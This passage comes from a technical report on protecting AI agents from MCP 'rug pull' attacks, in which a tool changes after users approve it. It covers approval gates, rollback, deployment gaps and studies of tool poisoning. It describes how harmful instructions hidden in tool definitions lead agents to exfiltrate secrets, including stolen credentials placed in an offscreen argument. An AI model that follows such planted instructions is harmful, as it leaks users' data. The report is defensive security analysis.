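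Running both checks takes a typical team little time or money. One review and one audit take about 131 seconds and cost just over a cent in model fees, so checking 18 updates a month would take about 40 minutes and cost 21 cents. Kan and colleagues' programs were small, and a large server would take longer.

### Blocking, holding or warning

The gate can respond to a mismatch in three ways:

| Response | Suitable cases |
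|---|---|
| Block | An invalid signature; a revoked key; a missing hash for an approved tool; an attempt to reach a forbidden file or address |
| Hold for review | New code or dependencies; a changed definition; a new host; a failed probe |
| Warn and continue | An unusual but plausible answer from a read-only tool; a change to catalogue text that the model never reads |

For a local tool such as `get_exchange_rate`, the gate can hold an update for review while the agent keeps using the approved version. The delay is harmless unless the old version has a serious flaw. With `send_email`, the provider decides which version runs, so if the tool's definition changes, the gate has to block the tool until someone has reviewed the change.

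A person can review a call more quickly than an update. Yuan and colleagues' gate pauses the agent for up to five minutes while a person decides whether to allow a call. That is enough time to check a recipient but rarely enough to read new code. If nobody answers in time, the gate should refuse the call.

The agent also shouldn't automatically replace a refused tool with another that has a similar description. Chen and colleagues allow this when their probes give no clear answer, but note that their limit on errors doesn't cover the replacement. An attacker who could make the genuine tool fail its probes might get an impostor chosen in its place.

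#### What the reviewer needs to see

A message that a hash has changed doesn't help anyone decide what to do. The reviewer needs:

- the old and new definitions side by side, exactly as the model receives them, with hidden characters marked
- the changes to the code and to every dependency
- the old and new version numbers, and who signed each
- any change of host, launch command or requested permissions
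- the results of the automated review and the isolated audit, including what they couldn't examine

The gate can't recover the old text from a hash, so it has to store a full copy of what the user approved. The public registry can't supply a copy either, because it doesn't keep tool definitions. Kraishan recommends that the registry publish the differences between versions of the records it does keep, in a form that clients can read.

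The reviewer also has to look at current data. A scanner that Bharti runs had 747 verdicts on descriptions that were no longer in the registry. About half were already out of date when the scanner made them, because it had read an old copy of the registry.

#### A change without a new version

A definition or package that changes while its version number stays the same is more suspicious than an ordinary update. Developers normally give a new release a new number, and neither npm nor PyPI lets them replace the files of a published version. A different hash for the same version could therefore mean someone altered the files on the user's machine or the client downloaded them from a different source.

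A mismatch can also have innocent causes. Dependencies can change while the version stays the same, as they did on Corelight's server. Some programs build their descriptions while they run, and remote providers often deploy new code without changing the version they report.

For a local tool, the reviewer can install the same version on a clean machine and compare hashes. If the clean copy matches the approved hash, something changed on the user's machine. If it matches the new hash, the change probably came from a dependency, the publisher or the download source.

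A new version number is not reassuring in itself, since postmark-mcp's harmful release had one.

### Renewing the baseline

After approving an update, the team should replace the tool's hashes, recorded responses and effects baseline together. If it replaces only the hashes, the next probes could raise an alarm about the approved change. The team should record the new responses and effects by running the reviewed version in an isolated environment, because a recording made during real use could include an attack.

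If only outside data has changed, as with a weather service, the team can record new responses and leave the hashes unchanged. In either case, it should keep the old baseline so it can later detect a series of small changes that each looked acceptable.

An expiry date on approvals can't replace these comparisons. Of Bharti's 747 outdated verdicts, only 13 had passed their expiry date. His scanner now marks a verdict as outdated when the hash no longer matches, but it doesn't clear a server that failed. A gate should do the same, because otherwise a malicious publisher could escape a rejection by rewording a description.

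### Rolling back

If a reviewer rejects an update that is already running, the team can go back to the last approved version. This is simple only if the gate kept the complete package, its dependencies and its settings. It can then follow these steps:

1. Stop new calls to the tool.
2. Discard any calls that are waiting.
3. Start the old version from the stored files and compare its hashes.
4. Give the model the old definition.
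5. Send the recorded probes, then allow calls again.

Step 2 matters because an older version can interpret the same call differently. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* describes a test in which GitHub's server was rolled back from version 1.4 to 1.3 while calls to create a repository were waiting. Every waiting call then became a request for a public repository, although the model had written it for version 1.4, which made repositories private by default. A Microsoft Azure server had a similar difference between versions, and the older one left public network access on.

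Discarding every waiting call also loses some safe ones. The study compared this approach with a more selective method, which works out what each call would do on the other version and allows it only if the effect stays within what the user approved. With six waiting calls, three of which would have become public, requiring the exact version stopped all six, while the selective method stopped only the three harmful ones. But this method requires someone to write and review an analysis for each server, so most teams would probably find it easier to let the model write the calls again.

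Older versions can also work less well. Liu and colleagues tested agents with real past versions of servers and found task scores 4% to 12% lower than with the current versions. They appear to have written the tasks for the current versions, which may explain part of the difference.

A rollback also breaks the rule that a client should never accept a version older than the newest it has seen. An administrator should have to authorise the exception for one named version, so that an attacker can't use a rollback to bring back an old flaw. For `send_email`, the team can only stop using it or switch to another provider.

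### When the change is an urgent security fix

Holding back an update is risky if the update fixes a flaw attackers already know about. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* gives two examples in which the fix left the relevant tool definition unchanged. Version 0.22.2 of DBHub, a server for working with databases, could change data in its read-only mode, while version 0.22.6 rejected the same call. An older version of a server for Git, the version-control program, accepted an argument that made it create a file, and the newer version rejected that argument. A gate that pinned only definitions would let both fixes through, but it also wouldn't detect a rollback that removed them.

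A gate that pins code would hold both. The team can then stop using the tool, or limit it so that the flaw can't do harm. With DBHub, an administrator could give the server a read-only database account. This protects the data without running any unreviewed code, so the team can take its time reviewing the update.

If neither option is practical, the team needs a faster review. The gate can verify the signature and run the automated review and audit in a few minutes. A person can then compare the code changes with the published description of the flaw. A fix that also adds a network address or dependency should go back to the normal queue unless the developer can explain why the addition is necessary. The team can run the new version under the old permissions and complete the full review afterwards.

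An attacker can call any update an urgent fix, so the label alone shouldn't shorten the review. The team should look for a notice from someone other than the publisher, such as an entry in a public vulnerability database, though a real flaw may take days to appear there.

For `send_email`, the provider installs the fix on its own servers, and the client may never learn of the flaw. If the provider announces it, the user can only decide whether to keep using the tool until it is fixed.

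## What is deployed today and what holds the rest back

Most of the checks exist in some form, but few run by default in an ordinary agent program. Since July 2025, Cursor has asked for approval again whenever a server's launch entry changes. Waxell's *MCP Rug Pull Attack* (2026), a vendor's blog post, may overstate the gap by claiming that no client asks for approval again when an approved tool's description changes. It cites a July 2026 study of concealment in which none of eight techniques triggered a new approval. This seems to be Rashidi's study, which used a research client with a simulated approval view, so it would be weak evidence about real products.

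| Check | Specified | Released | On by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice that a tool list has changed | In MCP, as an option for servers | In MCP's Python kit | Only if the client subscribes |
| New approval after a launch entry changes | Left to each client | In Cursor, from version 1.3 | Yes, in Cursor |
| Comparison of definitions with the approved ones | In drafts, including Microsoft's | In some scanners and research software | In none of the agent frameworks examined so far |
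| Fixed hashes for packages and dependencies | By package managers | Yes | Often not, as Corelight found |
| Signed tool definitions | In drafts (ETDI, MCPS) | As demonstration code | No |
| Recorded responses and effects baselines | In research papers | As research software | No |

Very few figures exist on how many people use any protection of this kind. About 17% of users switch on the read-only mode of GitHub's server, according to a March 2026 post on a Model Context Protocol (2026) blog, which attributes the figure to Sam Morrow of GitHub's MCP team. That mode isn't an integrity check, and people who need to edit a repository have good reason to leave it off. Still, the figure suggests that a protection users have to find for themselves may reach only a minority.

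### The protocol and the registry

Under the specification of 28 July 2026, a client can notice a changed tool definition but has no clear duty to act on it. Servers must now attach two fields to every tool list, according to the change log (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The `ttlMs` field is the expiry hint. The `cacheScope` field, set to `public` or `private`, controls whether a shared program between client and server, such as a company's gateway, may store the list.

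A gateway could hash a public list once, compare it with the approved version, and give that copy to every agent in the company until it expires. Private lists would need a separate comparison for each user.

Requests to remote servers can also include the tool's name in an HTTP header, as an example in the Model Context Protocol (2026) announcement shows. A gateway can then look up the tool's approval record without reading the message body, though it still has to read the body to check the arguments.

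A tool definition has no standard field for a version number or a hash. The tools page of the Model Context Protocol (2026) specification also leaves the user interface to developers. It recommends, but doesn't require, that a person be able to deny calls, so a client can comply with that page without ever prompting the user about a changed tool.

The official registry doesn't provide tool definitions either. Its record format has no place for them, and Kraishan found none in its 72,606 version records. About 73% of the records name a package and 36% a remote address. A client can use the registry to look up a package's version or a server's address, but not to check the text that the model reads.

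Work on a common rule has barely begun. Model Context Protocol's *Security Charter*, dated 13 June 2026, set up an interest group with six topics on its agenda. Metere's proposal for attested servers was a draft, and work on reporting flaws in the software kits was in progress. The other four were open, with nobody assigned to lead them:

- what a notice of a changed tool list should mean after approval
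- whether supply-chain integrity belongs in the protocol, the registry or a separate standard
- how to identify a tool across servers
- whether a tool's declared capabilities are hints or binding promises

The charter also leaves open whether a change after approval counts as a new version, a reason to ask the user again, or a security event. The interest group can't settle this alone because, under the project's rules for *Working and Interest Groups*, interest groups discuss problems and working groups build the solutions. A later copy of the charter on the Model Context Protocol site describes the security group's main role as initially vetting topics and passing them on, and replaces the fortnightly calls with monthly ones.

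### What agent programs do

The evidence on individual programs is incomplete. Check Point tested Cursor with edits to the launch entry, but not with a definition that changes while the entry stays the same. In the experiment by Kan and colleagues, Claude Code, Codex CLI and five other programs ran changed code without asking. Neither group tested VS Code or ChatGPT, so their results don't show how those two handle changes to an approved tool.

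In *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026) used four kinds of attack to compare seven clients' defences against tool poisoning. Every client except Gemini CLI used Claude Sonnet 4.5, so differences between the other six came from the clients. Five of the seven did not check tool definitions before the model read them.

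The approval screens also had weaknesses. Cline and Claude's command-line client displayed tool descriptions during set-up, but important details were harder to see when the agent later made a call. Claude Desktop and Cline listed every argument of a call, but users had to scroll sideways to read long values. In one demonstration, stolen credentials were in an argument called `sidenote`, beyond the visible part of the window, so a user who clicked "Approve" without scrolling would have sent them.

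Scanning a tool's definition for suspicious text also does not check whether the definition matches the approved one. A client that only scans the text could accept a new `send_email` field for a second recipient, because the field's wording may look harmless.

### What agent frameworks do

Developers often build their own agents on a framework, a library that connects a model to its tools. Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) tested eleven frameworks, plus OpenAI's API without a framework, in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, a paper for a November 2026 workshop. The most popular framework, LangChain, had 126 million downloads a month.

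In each test, an agent connected to two servers. One was benign and offered tools for reading files and sending web requests. The other had harmful instructions in its tool definitions or, in some scenarios, its responses. A shared folder held a fake secret, and the user asked for something harmless. Covering every combination of the 12 set-ups, 18 models and 45 attack scenarios took 9,720 tests, which ran on 22–24 July 2026.

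Attacks succeeded in 22.9% of the tests that produced a verdict. The choice of model made much more difference than the choice of framework:

| Compared | Lowest success rate | Highest success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 18 models | 0.4% (Claude Fable 5) | 49.7% (Amazon Nova Pro) |
| All 12 set-ups | 4.6% (AG2) | 34.4% (smolagents) |
| The 9 most similar set-ups | 23.4% | 26.1% |

The 22.9% figure includes every test in which the agent made a call that served the attack. A request reached the researchers' receiver in 8% of tests, and in 2.8% of tests that request contained the secret. These lower figures probably understate the danger, because in 1,067 tests the agent put the receiver's address in a call to one of the malicious server's own tools. A real attacker would have received those calls, but the tools in the tests only recorded them and returned a placeholder.

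Shaikh and Montaruli also read the code and found no framework with a deliberate defence against poisoned definitions. None compared a tool's description with the one in an earlier list. All requested the tool list at most once per session, so a definition that changed during a session would reach the model only in the next session, when the framework would accept it as if the tool were new. The July revision of MCP removed sessions a few days after the tests, so later releases may behave differently.

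Two set-ups resisted attacks by accident. Pydantic AI refuses to load two tools with the same name, which blocked 14 scenarios before any model was involved. AG2 rarely completed the outgoing call. In five set-ups, the test code merged the two servers' tools and kept the malicious one when names clashed, because the frameworks' connectors would otherwise have failed or dropped one of the tools. Some of those frameworks might have blocked the same scenarios in ordinary use, so the comparison may be unfair to them.

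#### Does the client or the model matter more?

Huang and colleagues conclude that the client matters more than the model, whereas Shaikh and Montaruli find that the model matters more. Huang and colleagues kept the model almost constant, so their test can't compare the two effects. They also tested finished applications, which have built-in prompts and approval screens that frameworks usually leave to the developer.

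The framework averages also hide some differences. For Llama 4 Maverick, success rates varied by 36.5 percentage points across the nine similar set-ups. The model and the framework both matter, and a well-chosen model can greatly reduce the risk from harmful instructions added to a tool's description, but it can't do the same for changed code.

Neither study gives a success rate for rug pulls. Shaikh and Montaruli included them in their scenarios but didn't report their results separately. They recommend storing hashes of tool definitions and alerting on any mismatch, but they tested only a scanner that looks for suspicious text. The scanner rejected 20 of the 45 scenarios. It also flagged nine of 125 harmless descriptions, six of which merely mentioned another tool by name, for example to say which one to use instead.

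### Products that compare definitions

Microsoft's draft gateway specification includes pinning, but the gateway compares hashes only when a server registers its tools again or during a periodic scan. Before each call, the gateway checks whether the tool is on a list of forbidden or permitted tools, whether it needs a person's approval, and whether the agent has reached its call limit.

A mismatch must raise a critical alert, but the rules for this comparison include no instruction to refuse the tool. They do require the gateway to update the "stored fingerprint version". If a developer took this to mean replacing the stored hash, the changed tool would trigger one alert and then pass later checks.

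Zuplo, which sells a gateway, wrote in June 2026 that its product could limit which tools agents see, manage their credentials and record every call, but could not yet store a tool's definition and block the tool when the definition changed. Zuplo called such a check the guarantee that customers actually want.

Among scanners, the version of mcp-scan that Ameur and colleagues tested hashed only descriptions. Their own program goes further but is research software.

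An operating-system maker could require more. Stanley's *MCP security isn't inevitable* describes Microsoft's plans for a Windows registry of MCP servers. The requirements would include code signing, a verified package identity, declared privileges and limits on silent changes to tools. This account is second-hand, and the requirements would cover only servers in that registry.

### Technical obstacles

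The hardest technical obstacle is that users can't inspect the code behind a remote tool such as `send_email`. Remote attestation could help, but a provider would have to rebuild its service around special hardware and would have little reason to do so unless customers demanded it. A large customer could require it by contract, but an individual user lacks that leverage.

Behavioural baselines have a related problem, because they must be recorded while the tool is free of malicious behaviour. For `send_email`, nobody outside the provider can confirm that it was.

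The lack of standard tests is easier to fix. Each research group builds its own tools and attacks and chooses its own measure of success, so a buyer can't compare one monitor with another. But a repeatable test is possible. When Shaikh and Montaruli ran their full set of tests twice, 93.5% of individual results were identical and the overall success rate changed by 0.1 percentage points.

A standard test for changed tools would need an agreed collection of harmful and harmless updates, with every version preserved. The main obstacle is finding the money to build it and keep it current.

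### Updates, alarms and delay

Clients leave out hash comparison because of the time people would have to spend on approvals. The comparison itself takes only about a millisecond for a tool's definition. Users already have a convenient alternative in automatic updates, which bring new features and security fixes without anyone having to read them. A user who pins every tool and never reviews an update will eventually be running old code with known flaws.

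One compromise is to wait before accepting routine updates. A team that held every release for two weeks would never have installed version 1.0.16 of postmark-mcp, because Koi exposed it after eight days. The delay does little harm if urgent fixes can skip it. But it helps only if someone else discovers the problem in time, and an attacker can keep an update harmless for longer than two weeks.

*Detecting MCP Rug Pulls When an Approved Tool Rewrites Its Own Description*, a practitioner's blog post on trackr.live, reports that most alerts about changed tool definitions are false alarms caused by ordinary version updates. It recommends sending alerts that coincide with a new version to a re-approval queue instead of to the security team. This is sensible, provided that someone reads the changes before re-approving the tool.

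Client makers have an incentive to limit how often they prompt users. Extra prompts annoy users immediately, while the attacks they prevent usually go unnoticed. A client that prompts more often than its competitors may therefore look worse, even if it is safer.

### Problems of coordination

The registry would need little space to store hashes of tool definitions. Kraishan's scanner found 69,027 tool declarations in 4,238 code repositories, or about 16 per repository. At 32 bytes per hash, storing 16 hashes for each of the registry's 72,606 version records would take about 37 megabytes.

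Deciding what to store is harder. Some local tools build their descriptions while they run, and a remote server's tool list may depend on the user's access rights, so a server may have no single official list. The registry would also have to trust the publisher's definitions or start each server to check them. These difficulties affect only some servers, so they don't explain why the registry has no field for definitions at all. Adding one requires agreement on a format and on who must keep the definitions up to date.

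Setting up a shared signing authority also depends mostly on agreement. npm and PyPI already use Sigstore to record how packages were built, which shows that competing organisations can rely on a common service. MCP has no agreed rule for whose signatures clients should accept for tool definitions. A single authority could exclude small developers or charge them for approval. Several authorities would reduce that risk, but each client would have to choose among them.

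#### Who is responsible

The clearest coordination problem is that each group expects another to do the checking. Shaikh and Montaruli reported five problems to four organisations, which rejected all five reports:

| Project | Reason for rejection |
|---|---|
| MCP software kit | Clients should review tool calls; a notice from an attacker's server offers no protection |
| LangChain (two reports) | The library is meant to pass on exactly what the server sends; skipping a check on tool inputs is intended behaviour |
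| AutoGen (Microsoft) | The attacker must already control the server, and the documentation describes servers as trusted |
| Haystack (deepset) | Users choose which servers to trust and should vet them like any other outside service |

The maintainers of the MCP kit are right that a malicious server won't announce its own rug pull, but this is no argument against pinning, because a client that compares hashes doesn't need the announcement. Reviewing calls isn't a substitute for pinning, because the calls to postmark-mcp looked normal after the tool became malicious.

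Microsoft's answer fits a server that a company runs itself, but it fits less well when an outside provider was trustworthy at approval and its server later changed owners. deepset did agree to explain the risk more clearly in its documentation.

Cursor reacted differently to Check Point's report and released a fix within two weeks. Its own approval prompt had failed to cover what the user approved, so the fault was clearly Cursor's. This is only one example, but it suggests vendors act faster when a problem counts as a flaw in their own product. An explicit rule in the MCP specification, such as a requirement to ask for approval again when a tool's definition changes, could make a missing check count as such a flaw.

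In March 2026, the Coalition for Secure AI (2026), an industry group, published recommendations for such rules in MCP. It reports that it is working on them with Anthropic and the protocol's maintainers. The current specification still leaves most of these decisions to clients.

### Where the check belongs

Those who favour putting checks in the protocol and the registry argue that one change there could reach every client. Kraishan wants the registry to store versions of tool definitions and to treat a move to another host as a change that needs fresh consent. New users would benefit most, because they have no earlier hash of their own to compare against. A public record could also expose a server that sends one victim a different definition from the one everyone else receives.

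But a dishonest publisher could register the harmful definition too, and then the registry's copy would match the server's. The registry also can't block a call, so clients would still have to compare the two.

A second view is that the check belongs in the client or gateway, which handles every message and can refuse a call. The maintainers of the MCP kit place the responsibility there. *MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) gives this view qualified support. It divides an MCP system into six layers, from the model to the registry, and assigns each attack to the earliest layer that could prevent it, with a second layer as a fallback.

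They describe the application around the model as the last point at which software can stop a call before the tool runs. They find existing defences weakest in the application, network connection and supply chain layers. They based their assignments on judgement about who controls what, not on tests of which defence works best.

The drawback of this approach is that every client has to build and maintain the same check, and a faulty check leaves that client's users exposed. A company can instead put one gateway in front of all its agents, but it then has to make sure that no agent connects to a server directly. This is most likely to happen with local servers, because the client launches them on the user's machine.

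Supporters of operating-system confinement assume that some harmful updates will get through. A sandbox limits the damage even if nobody detects the change, and it needs no cooperation from the publisher. But it can't confine a remote tool or stop harm through permitted channels, and someone has to write or review a policy for each tool.

These views are compatible and differ largely on who should act first. For changed definitions, the client is the best place to start because it can store the approved text and compare it with the new text it receives. The client's maker can add this check without waiting for a new standard. A registry record would later extend that protection to new users. For local code, the program that launches the tool should check the files, and the operating system should confine the process.

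None of the three can check the code of a remote tool like `send_email`, because all of them are outside the provider's computers.
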